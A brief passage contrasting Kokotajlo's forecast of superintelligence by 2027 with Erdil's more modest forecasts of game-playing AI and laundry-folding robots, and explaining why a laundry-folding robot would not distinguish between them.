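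For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence. Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop, and robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will probably do all of that too, so a robot folding laundry at the end of 2027 would not show which of them was right.
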